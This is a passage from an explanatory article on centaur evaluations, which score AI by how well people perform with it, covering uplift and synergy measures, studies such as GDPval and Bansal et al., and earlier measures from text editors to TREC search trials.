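# Centaur Evaluations: Scoring AI by How Well People Perform With It

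## What a human-AI team score measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI models with each other and often with people. In most benchmarks, the model works alone. In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI do a task together through a specified interface, and their work is scored by a specified rule. Researchers in economics and machine learning have proposed such tests because many people use AI to help with their own work, and a model's score when it works alone may not show how well people will do with it.

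The usual alternative is the human-parity benchmark, which compares the scores of an AI working alone with those of people working alone on the same tasks. Researchers call a model that comes out ahead "superhuman", but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that on many benchmarks this means only that the model beat the average accuracy of the people tested. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting convention that machine learning researchers treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline.

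OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025) is a careful example. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional would deliver. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by professionals and models, though they may have recognised a few models by their style. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or equalled the professional's. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in *Introducing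 GPT-5.5*.

Figures like these are evidence about whether an AI could do a task instead of a person. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to ask how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with the AI's help. GDPval's win rates don't measure this, because no professional in the comparisons worked with a model. Patwardhan and colleagues did estimate the time and money an expert might save by trying a model first, checking its output and redoing the work where it fell short. But they assumed this routine, and real users may check less carefully or give up sooner.

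A comparison can also leave people out altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on a variant of GDPval as Elo ratings, which rank contestants by their results against each other, and gives no win rate against professionals.

### Uplift and synergy

To describe a team, an evaluator needs three results on the same task. A solo score is the result of the AI alone, or of the person alone. The team score is the result of the person and the AI together. Write H for the person's solo score, A for the AI's solo score and T for the team score. Two differences then matter:

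Uplift = T − H

Synergy = T − max(H, A)

The expression max(H, A) is the larger of the two solo scores. In practice, all three scores are averages over many attempts, since one person may have a good day on a single task.

Suppose a person alone scores 40 out of 100, the AI alone scores 90, and the two together score 80. Uplift is 80 − 40 = +40, so the person scores twice as high with the AI as without it. Synergy is 80 − 90 = −10, so the AI would have scored higher without the person. A company selling the AI as an assistant could truthfully report a large success, while a manager deciding whether to involve the person at all could read the same experiment as a failure.

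If the AI alone scores 60 instead and the other two numbers stay the same, uplift is still +40, but synergy becomes 80 − 60 = +20. The pair now scores higher than either member does alone.

Uplift and synergy are equal when the person is at least as good as the AI, because max(H, A) is then H. When the AI is better, uplift exceeds synergy by A − H, which is 50 points in the first case and 20 in the second. The gap therefore grows as AI gets further ahead of people at a task. On a scale that ends at 100, a team whose AI scores 90 alone can show at most +10 of synergy, however well its members work together, while uplift could still reach +60 if the person scores 40 alone.

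Measured results show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. The table lists two of those tasks alongside the invented cases.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, stronger AI | 40 | 90 | 80 | +40 | −10 |
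| Invented case, weaker AI | 40 | 60 | 80 | +40 | +20 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The AI gave more uplift on the hotel reviews, but only the bird task showed positive synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer. Across the 106 experiments they pooled, the average uplift was positive but the average synergy was not.

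The better measure depends on whether anyone could use the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that uplift serves an important purpose where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A clinic that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis gains little from learning that the software would score higher on its own. If the clinic were free to automate diagnosis, it could use whichever of the two performed better alone, and only synergy would give it a reason, at least on quality, to combine them.

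*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits synergy into two conditions. The joint decision must be right more often than the person's own (human augmentation) and more often than the AI's own (AI augmentation). The 40/90/80 team meets only the first condition.

Some test designers try to avoid having to choose between uplift and synergy. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for programming with AI, sets out the principle that an AI working alone should have a negligible chance of success on the benchmark's tasks, and that the team's expected score should exceed the person's by at least a set margin. If the AI scores close to zero alone, the person's solo score is always the better one, so any uplift is also synergy. This holds only while AI does badly on the tasks alone, and newer models may quickly get better at them.

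Both measures also reflect any arbitrary choices in how the solo scores were obtained. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about images from ten benchmarks, varying how long the image stayed on screen and whether the question came before or after it. Average accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the harder condition and 6 in the easier one. The researchers also checked the reports on 101 image-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and only one of the other 49 mentioned a time limit. If a similar change of conditions added 14 points to H in the 40/90/80 case, uplift would fall from +40 to +26. Synergy would stay at −10, because the AI alone would still outscore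 the human alone.

The AI's solo score can vary even more. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) covers ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzle environments that come without instructions. Both scores belong to the same OpenAI model, run with different connecting software and reasoning settings. A team that scored 80% would beat the lower score but not the higher one. A claim of synergy therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how the AI was run when it was tested alone.

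### Turing's test and the "Turing trap"

The motive for team scores came largely from a worry about where tests of human likeness lead. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine succeeds if an interrogator conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that this imitation game shaped AI evaluation for seven decades by making outward behaviour the only evidence that counts. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is concerned instead with wages and power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that a machine built to match what workers already do makes it easy for employers to replace them. Workers then lose bargaining power, first over pay and later in politics, and income flows to the people who control the technology. He calls this a trap because those who have lost out no longer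 have the means to change the arrangement. A machine that lets workers do something new has the opposite effect, because their employer still needs them. It may also create more value. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, for example, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine.

Brynjolfsson argues that incentives favour replacing people with machines. Researchers find human skills a convenient target because people have already shown that they are possible. Businesses can use a machine for an existing task without reorganizing much, and the US tax code taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labour. He proposes, among other remedies, a new set of practical benchmarks to steer developers towards systems that exceed what people could do alone.

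His evidence is mainly economic, such as the more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820 as machines made an hour of work more valuable. The essay does not measure how far benchmarks steer developers, and he concedes that most technologies both replace and assist people, depending on how they are deployed. The choice of team measure matters to this argument. An employer who looked only at quality would dismiss the person in the 40/90/80 team, despite an uplift of +40, because the AI scores higher alone. Positive synergy fits the argument better, because the person then contributes something the AI lacks, though that contribution may still be worth less than a salary.

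In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) turned the call for new benchmarks into a proposal and named centaur evaluations. A centaur in Greek myth is half human and half horse, and chess players already used the word for a person who plays with a computer's help, a form of the game that grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced.

### What a team evaluation has to fix

A team score depends on a good deal besides the model. Whoever runs the evaluation has to settle five matters in advance and report them with the result:

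- The people. The evaluator decides who takes part, how skilled they are at the task and how much training with the AI they receive.
- The interface. This covers what the person and the AI can each see and do, and who submits the final answer. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.
- The control condition, meaning what participants without the tested AI may use, such as nothing, a search engine or an older model. If people score 40 with nothing and 55 with a search engine, a team score of 80 amounts to an uplift of +40 or +25.
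- The budget of human time and computing. A team with an hour to spend may do far better than the same team with ten minutes.
- The scoring rule. Accuracy is the common choice, but Kulveit and colleagues would also record what the person learned, how much mental effort the work took and whether the person relied on the AI when it was right to do so.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a project page for the centaur proposal, expresses the budget with a formula borrowed from economics, Y = f(K, L). Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The computing budget can be counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Each model has its own function f. The person's solo score is f(0, L), the AI's is f(K, 0) and the team's is f(K, L).

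The same notation can express how much the person adds to the AI's performance, f(K, L) − f(K, 0). In the 40/90/80 case this is −10, so if the person spent 20 minutes on the task, each minute lowered the team's score by half a point on average. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also recommends reporting the marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, which is the change in performance for each additional minute. One model may do better than another when users are hurried but worse when they are patient, and a single team score would not show this. The notation is less suited to control conditions because f(0, L) describes a person with no AI, so an evaluator who gives the control group an older model has to add that in words.

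Even a well-specified comparison can mislead if people choose for themselves whether to use the AI. The volunteers may be more skilled or more motivated than the rest, and would have scored higher anyway. A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the experimenter can attribute differences in results to the condition. For example, tossing a coin for each of 200 participants would put roughly half in the AI group and half in the control group. Skill and motivation then even out between the groups on average, as do traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave small groups unequal, so researchers report a margin of uncertainty around the result.

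The difference between the two groups' average scores is an estimate of uplift. To estimate synergy, the experimenter must also run the AI alone on the same tasks and score it by the same rule. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many studies focus on whether people improve with the AI's help.

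## The case for scoring teams, and the case for scoring AI alone

Evaluators could run trials like these for every new model, but team scores are still rare. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argued that they should become routine in a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Kulveit, Leech, Gavenčiak and Douglas argued the same in a 2026 position paper there. Neither paper reports a team evaluation of its own, so both rely on argument and other people's experiments.

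Haupt and Brynjolfsson give three reasons for putting people into evaluations. The first, familiar from Brynjolfsson's essay on the Turing trap, is that new benchmarks would steer developers towards helping people instead of replacing them. The second is that team tests measure qualities that matter only when someone is using the system, such as whether a user can understand its explanations. The third is that team tests can be harder and more realistic than existing benchmarks, many of which stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly.

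The claim about the direction of research is the most ambitious, and the other two don't depend on it. A hospital choosing diagnostic software may want to know whether its doctors will catch the software's errors, regardless of how the test affects future products. On realism, Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluations at Work* that solo benchmarks measure a model's potential under idealized conditions. For example, developers sometimes query a model many times and take a majority vote, which few customers will do. They add that even exams for people predict work poorly: scores on the US medical school admission test predict later multiple-choice results but not clinical performance in the first year of residency. That is a reason to doubt solo scores, but it doesn't show that team scores predict any better. Team tests can also be unrealistic, since spending an hour in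 an experiment with an unfamiliar interface is not much like doing a job.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests several ways to run a centaur evaluation. Contestants could bring their own human partners, or the organizers could recruit crowdworkers. Evaluators could open an existing benchmark to teams, which is quicker, or design new tasks around collaboration, which may come closer to real work. They could also keep transcripts of the teams' work, which can show where a team went wrong and help other users learn to work better. Companies could compare models among their own users. The lab was still preparing its own evaluations when it published these suggestions.

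### Reading a model comparison from the production function

The formula Y = f(K, L) lets an evaluator compare models at several budgets of computing (K) and human time (L) instead of at a single budget. The table gives invented scores for two models, each allowed 200,000 tokens, and for people with no AI.

| | No human time | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70 | 74 | 76 |
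| Model Q | 60 | 68 | 83 |
| Person alone | – | 30 | 55 |

A solo leaderboard would put model P 10 points ahead of model Q. P also leads when the user has ten minutes, but Q leads by 7 points when the user has an hour. If the scores change at a constant rate between those times, the models tie at about 33 minutes. Someone answering routine customer emails would therefore do better with P, and someone drafting a contract would probably do better with Q.

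The marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, explains the reversal. From minute 10 to minute 60, each extra minute adds an average of 0.04 points with P and 0.3 with Q. P achieves most of its score without help, while Q's results keep improving as the user corrects it. Synergy at 60 minutes is 76 − 70 = +6 for P and 83 − 60 = +23 for Q.

The lab also recommends reporting the marginal value of computing, ∂f/∂K, the gain from each additional token. Suppose human time costs $1 a minute, another 200,000 tokens cost $4, and those tokens would raise P's 60-minute score by 2 points and Q's by 0.8. For P, a dollar spent on tokens adds 0.5 points, while a dollar spent on human time adds about 0.04. For Q, the gains are 0.2 points from tokens and 0.3 from human time. A manager with money left over should therefore spend it on more computing for P or more time for Q's user.

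Evaluators who test AI alone have begun to think about budgets in a similar way. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, sets out metrics based on two curves, which plot an AI agent's score and a human's score separately against the money, tokens or time used. These correspond to f(K, 0) and f(0, L), with no curve for the two working together. Even when AI is tested alone, the budget can change the result a good deal. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 machine learning challenges. Each would probably take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, but an AI agent's run costs at most a few dollars.

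The formula also has a weakness, because L gives an expert's minute the same weight as a novice's. An evaluator therefore has to estimate a separate function for each kind of user, and each additional function requires more participants.

### More than the quality of the result

The production function describes only what a team produces. The broader scoring that Kulveit and colleagues favour has 13 metrics in three groups.

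| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Outcome quality, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration, agency |
| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience |

"Agency" means the person's sense of control, and "trust calibration" means relying on the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would weight the metrics differently for different kinds of work. They would emphasize turn-taking and maintaining flow when two partners write code together in real time. When a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, they would look at how many errors the person catches and whether the person stays attentive. They don't propose numerical weights, so two evaluators could collect the same 13 measurements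 and rank the models differently.

They don't expect developers to run human studies on every version of a model. Their plan has three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability quickly and cheaply.
2. Surrogates, such as AI models that stand in for the human partner, help developers try out designs for collaboration at moderate cost.
3. Tests with real participants assess systems that are close to deployment, or establish a first team score in a new field.

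For a first benchmark, they suggest real issues from GitHub, a website where programmers share and maintain software. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change. Participants would work in one of four conditions: a human alone, an AI alone, a human and an AI working at the same time, or a human and an AI working separately in turns. The evaluators would count the issues resolved, check code quality and record the time taken. They would also note how often people accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether they were right to. Participants would solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything.

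This design would score programmers alone, the AI alone, and two ways of working together on the same tasks, enough to calculate uplift and synergy for each way of working. It would also distinguish tools that leave programmers better at their job from tools that only help them close the current issue. But while *CentaurEval* tries to keep the AI from doing well alone, this proposal does not, so a strong coding model might leave little room for positive synergy. A model may also have seen the solutions during training, since the tasks are old issues from public projects.

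The two papers have different aims. Kulveit and colleagues write that Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour remains relevant, while they themselves also see team tests as a way to promote helpful behaviour in AI, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and teaching the user. This difference could affect which model scores highest. An AI that stops to explain its work may lower the team's output this week but raise the person's skill over a year, and it would score worse on a test that measures only output.

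Some of the behaviour they want may not help even in the long run. In a financial valuation task, Lepine and colleagues found that AI material generally improved people's work, but helped less when it was far from what the user already knew. The researchers warn that an AI designed to keep introducing new ideas could make the work worse. Evaluators can detect this with a team test, but not with a list of desirable traits.

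Kulveit and colleagues also point out that one branch of AI testing already scores teams. When testers assess whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, they measure what a person could do with the model. The model's solo score would greatly understate the risk.

### Why the more accurate model can be the worse teammate

Solo benchmarks may not be enough for choosing between models, because the model that performs best alone does not necessarily make the best team with a person. A small example shows why.

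Model A is right 90% of the time, but its stated confidence tells the user nothing about which answers are wrong. The user, who is right 80% of the time alone, does best to accept everything, and the team scores 90%. Model B is right only 85% of the time. On 70% of cases, however, it is confident, and there it is right 98% of the time. The user accepts those answers and works out the rest unaided:

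0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.686 + 0.240 = 0.926

The team with B scores 92.6%, even though B is the weaker model. B would be right only about 55% of the time on the cases where its confidence is low, so the user's 80% is a large improvement. Uplift is +10 with A and +12.6 with B. Synergy is zero with A and +7.6 with B.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the general rule. In their model, a user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the task costs λ points of effort. Let p be the AI's confidence, which the user takes to be the true probability that the answer is right, and let a be the user's own accuracy. The two options are then worth, on average:

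Accept: p − (1 − p)β

Solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

Setting the first at least equal to the second and rearranging gives the condition for accepting:

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. When the AI's confidence is lower, the user ignores its answer, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's performance. But ordinary training rewards accuracy on every case. If a model is too simple to do well on all of them, training may improve answers the user would discard at the expense of answers the user would accept.

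Counting the user's effort can also reverse the result of the example. With β = 1, the team using A earns 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80 points per case, with no deduction for effort because its user solves no cases. The team using B earns 0.852 − 0.3λ. B is the better teammate only if λ, the deduction for each case the user solves, is below about 0.17, or about a sixth of what a right answer earns. A larger penalty for mistakes justifies more effort. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, B is better as long as λ is below about 0.87.

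The example also assumes that the user is as accurate on B's uncertain cases as on any others, but those cases may be hard for people too. If the user's accuracy on them fell to 70%, the team with B would score 89.6%, slightly below the team with A. The two teams would tie if the user's accuracy on those cases were about 71%.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users instead of people. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and trained two kinds of model on each. In the main comparison, the simulated user was always right but lost half a point for solving a case. Training the models for the team's expected score instead of accuracy raised that score in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but often lowered the AI's own accuracy. However, the expected score rises with confidence in the correct answer. When the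 researchers counted only right and wrong decisions, using the same point values, the teams did worse in 9 of the 12. On the hospital data, a simple linear model's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the score from counted decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

A search through simpler versions of the datasets found models that were also better teammates by the counted measure on four of the six, but the training method did not reliably produce such models. On the credit-risk data, this particular user did best without the AI's help. After retraining, the linear model's predictions were always uncertain, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 48%. The team's expected score rose from 0.487 to 0.500, the same as the user would have scored with no AI.

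Kulveit and colleagues cite this work as empirical evidence that a more accurate AI can hurt a team because people struggle to predict complex models. But the simulated user had no such difficulty, since it knew the AI's confidence and acted on it rationally. The work shows that a team can, in principle, do worse with an AI that is more accurate on its own, but not how often this happens with real people.

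Real users may not follow the threshold rule. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of calibrated confidence, meaning that a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In one study, people tended to perform better when the reported confidence was skewed. In another, seeing confidence scores helped whether or not the scores were calibrated. One explanation is that the person knows things the model doesn't. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may have good reason to doubt an 80% confidence score that is accurate for the average patient. The paper also describes a mathematical result showing that a fixed rule for combining two calibrated predictors can sometimes do worse than the weaker of the two, unless the rule always follows the same predictor.

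A person and an AI can also fail because they know the same things. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. If both rely on the same textbook, she counts the textbook twice. When she trusts the AI fully and already has more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make her less accurate. But the paper's formula implies that, for such a worker, the damage grows only while the AI's evidence is less than a third as strong as her own. The result is therefore a reason to worry about weak assistants, and is less relevant to models far ahead of their users.

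### What can be said for testing AI alone

Solo tests are inexpensive, and anyone with access to the same model and settings can repeat them. A developer can test fifty versions of a model on identical tasks within days and see which changes helped. When people take part in the test, a better score might come from a better model, more skilled participants or more practice with the interface. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quick screening is useful, so standalone benchmarks are the first of their three tiers.

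Some systems also have to work without human help. A driverless car must brake for a child before a remote operator could react, so a test that let the operator assist would overstate the car's safety. Kulveit and colleagues concede this point, also using autonomous driving as their example, but add that the car still shares the road with human drivers and that people monitor the fleet, so a solo test covers only part of what needs checking.

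A harder problem for team tests is that people may contribute less as models improve. Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better alone than the teams that used it. Correcting people's trust would have recovered only about 2.6 points. In the example of models A and B, A might replace the person even on B's uncertain cases. If A kept its 90% accuracy on those cases, the two models would score 0.686 + 0.270 = 95.6% without a person. A's accuracy could well be lower on them, but A would still do better than the person if it stayed above the person's 80%.

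Once an AI scores 99% on its own, a team score mostly measures whether the user accepts its answers. Defenders of team tests can reply that many tasks have no answer key, and that people will still set the goals and live with the results. This is a good reason to test people with AI on open-ended work, but it gives little support to team versions of exam-style benchmarks.

Another assumption is that benchmarks steer development. Developers clearly care about them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) used interviews and computational analysis to link the rise of benchmarking to AI research's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that benchmark results can shape research priorities and inform investment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, let a few companies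 test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

This evidence shows that companies want high scores and that benchmarks can influence which methods researchers pursue, but not that solo tests lead companies to build replacements for people instead of assistants. A model that fixes bugs well alone may also be the one that programmers find most helpful. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite figures from the AI company Anthropic in which 52% of tasks done with its models were classed as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025, even though solo benchmarks dominated throughout. They also acknowledge that economic models of technical change seldom include leaderboards or benchmark design. Nobody has measured how much a switch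 to team scores would change what companies build. If the effect is small, Haupt and Brynjolfsson's argument about the direction of AI development fails, but their other two arguments are unaffected.

Even successful steering might not have the economic effect they want. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) dispute the idea that using human performance as a target must lead to fewer jobs and more inequality. They argue that automating one task often helps people with other tasks, or with their jobs as a whole. For example, software that diagnosed common illnesses as well as a doctor would automate part of the doctor's work, but it might let nurses treat many more patients themselves. In their view, the effect on inequality depends most on whose tasks the technology automates.

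This objection applies to team scores as well as solo ones. Separate trials of the diagnostic software might find that it helps doctors very little and nurses a great deal, but neither result would show what happens to the doctors' pay.

### Whether this is AI research

Kulveit and colleagues answer two further objections, both about which field should do the work. One is that some machine learning researchers may feel that studying users distracts from the core problems of AI. They reply that good collaboration depends on unsolved technical problems, such as how a model can adapt to its partner, explain itself to that partner and learn from new kinds of human feedback. They also suggest that intelligence is often best understood through interaction. That suggestion is more a matter of taste, and a researcher who wants to prove theorems by machine can reasonably ignore it.

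The other objection is that researchers in human-computer interaction already know how to do all this. They do have well-tested ways to measure trust, mental effort and shared understanding, but these rely on questionnaires, trained observers or asking people to think aloud as they work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such methods can't work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Evaluators would need substitutes that they could calculate from the record of a session, such as how often a user overrides the AI. They would then have to show that these substitutes accurately reflect trust, effort or understanding before any developer trained a model on them.

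The reply is fair, but it means that several of the 13 metrics are not ready for a leaderboard. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this should delay the programme, because good team benchmarks would give developers a reason to improve how people and AI work together. A team benchmark could start with what is easy to count, such as the number of issues a team resolves and the hours it takes, while researchers use smaller studies to work out how to measure trust and learning.

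## Earlier measures of people helped by machines

Researchers hoped that computers would make people more capable well before anyone tried to measure whether they did. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, came closest to proposing a unit. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities, and he measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers picks one, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby called this amplification because a small selection had brought about a larger one.

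Ashby compared the amplification of intelligence with the amplification of muscle. A workman can exert about a tenth of a horsepower himself but may control a thousand horsepower, which is 10,000 times as much. If a machine multiplied an average IQ of 100 by the same ratio, the result would be Ashby's "I.Q of a million".

Ashby's unit counts how many options someone has ruled out, so a telephone directory scores very high on it. The unit is also a poor measure of teamwork, because the designer of Ashby's machine sets the goal and the machine then searches for a solution without further help, so testing the machine alone would show most of what it could do.

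The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted a closer partnership between people and computers, tracked his own working hours in 1957 and described the results in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating or plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results to a common form, and then learned what he needed from them in seconds. If a computer had done all the preparation and nothing else had changed, he would have finished nearly seven times as fast. But he was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

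Licklider predicted that a person in partnership with a computer would do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone, which would now be called uplift. He did not predict lasting synergy, and he was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things. He expected the partnership to last perhaps 15 years, though he allowed that it might be 10 or 500. He also foresaw that the two partners' contributions would often blend too completely to be separated neatly.

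Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). In one demonstration, he made a task harder by tying a pencil to a brick and showed how much this slowed a person's handwriting. He had no test for augmentation itself, which he defined in a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. One sign of success was quicker comprehension, but to measure this an evaluator would need some way to tell when a person has understood a problem.

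### Text editors

Editing a document was much easier to time. For her 1979 Stanford thesis, Teresa Roberts compared four text editors, including NLS, from Engelbart's laboratory. Roberts and Moran (1983) extended the comparison to nine editors in *The Evaluation of Text Editors*. They timed experts on basic tasks, recorded how long the experts spent making and correcting errors, and measured how fast novices learned. They assessed each editor's range of functions by analysis rather than by experiment.

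The expert test had 53 tasks, marked in red on six short documents, the first two of which were for practice. Everyone made the same corrections, so differences in time could reveal differences between the text editors. In Roberts's first comparison, NLS and an editor made by Wang were significantly faster than the other two, TECO and Wylbur. Nobody did the tasks on paper, so the results rank the editors but don't measure the uplift over working without one.

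Other laboratories could repeat Roberts's test. Robertson, McCracken and Newell (1981) did so at Carnegie Mellon University in *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor*, using an editor for networks of linked screens. They tested five computer scientists who had used the editor for over a year, but discarded one person's data because he behaved unlike the others. The remaining four took about as long as Roberts's users had with TECO, the slowest editor she tested. With so few people, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the ZOG editor from TECO, although they could distinguish it from Wylbur.

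The test materials also fitted the editor badly. Roberts's documents were continuous text, and the researchers had to cut them into linked screens, so users lost time finding their way around. The experiment still helped the people building the software by exposing long delays on entering and leaving the editor. The team made changes partway through. The delays averaged 474 seconds for the first two users and 167 seconds for the last two.

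Robertson and colleagues also tried an early substitute for human testing, the keystroke-level model developed by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell. It predicts how long a task takes by adding up the time for each keystroke and 1.35 seconds for each moment of mental preparation. The model accounted for 88% of the time users spent editing, but only 49% of the time they spent moving between screens. It worked best on routine actions. It also needed a human session first, to supply the commands users chose and their typing speed.

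A more serious doubt was whether the tasks reflected everyday work. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) recorded over half a million keystrokes from six people writing their own reports and memos, and then had two experts do Roberts's tasks with the same editor. In everyday use, typing new text took 53% of working time, and altering or moving existing text took 2%. On Roberts's tasks the figures were 14% and 26%. An improvement that halved the time for altering and moving text would therefore save 13% of the time on the benchmark but only 1% in daily work. The benchmark figures come from only two experts, but the gap is large. Whiteside and colleagues recommended basing future tasks on records of actual use.

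A later review, also called *The evaluation of text editors* (1985), applied the method to three more editors. It reported three significant problems but still judged the method largely useful for its purpose.

### Search systems at many sites

Search systems are harder to compare because two people with the same question will type different queries and stop searching at different points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared collections of documents. Its Interactive Track added human searchers.

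*Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites* (Lagergren and Over, 1998) describes the track's attempt to compare groups directly. Nine sites tested 12 systems on six topics, using 210,158 articles from the *Financial Times*. Each site had its own searchers, so a high score might have come from skilled searchers rather than a good system. The organizers therefore used a shared control system as a reference point.

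Suppose searchers at one site score 0.45 with their own system and 0.40 with the control, while those at another site score 0.35 and 0.25. The first site has the higher score, but the second site's system improves more on the control, by 0.10 compared with 0.05. Subtracting the control score corrects for differences between sites if a change of site would raise or lower both systems' scores equally. It adds noise, because the comparison depends on four averages, each with its own error.

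*TREC-6 Interactive Track Report* (Over, 1998) found a significant effect of system overall, so the 12 systems probably did not all perform alike, but no difference between any two systems was significant. The choice of topic mattered most. Differences between searchers appeared only slightly more often than not, though a site with only a few searchers could easily have missed them.

The next year, according to the *TREC-7 Interactive Track Report*, the organizers stopped comparing sites and designed the shared framework to support comparisons only within each site. Each group compared an experimental system with its own control, using a rotation called a Latin square to keep the comparison fair. One searcher might handle topics 1 to 3 with the new system and topics 4 to 6 with the control, while another did the reverse. Each person searched a topic only once, but the group still tested both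 systems on every topic. According to NIST's *Interactive Track* slides, randomizing the order of topics for the 1999 round raised the minimum number of searchers from eight to twelve.

In the 1999 results, scores varied more by topic than by system. Searchers looked for as many different answers to a question as they could find and were scored on the share of known answers they found. Average scores ranged from 0.17 on the hardest topic to 0.53 on the easiest. Scores for the two systems at any one site never differed by more than 0.05, and at three of the six sites people did worse with the added feature than without it.

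The track continued in 2000 with six research groups, again without comparisons across sites (Hersh and Over, *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report*). By 2008, the search blog The Noisy Channel was referring to the track's "demise" and complaining of how little academic work there was on interactive search. The same post, *Multiple-Query Sessions*, welcomed a new formula for scoring a session of several queries.

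### Radiologists who read the same cases twice

Radiology could avoid the TREC rotation because a doctor who sees an X-ray again weeks later has usually forgotten it. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists read the same scans both with and without the software, normally at least four weeks apart, so the doctors and scans serve as their own controls.

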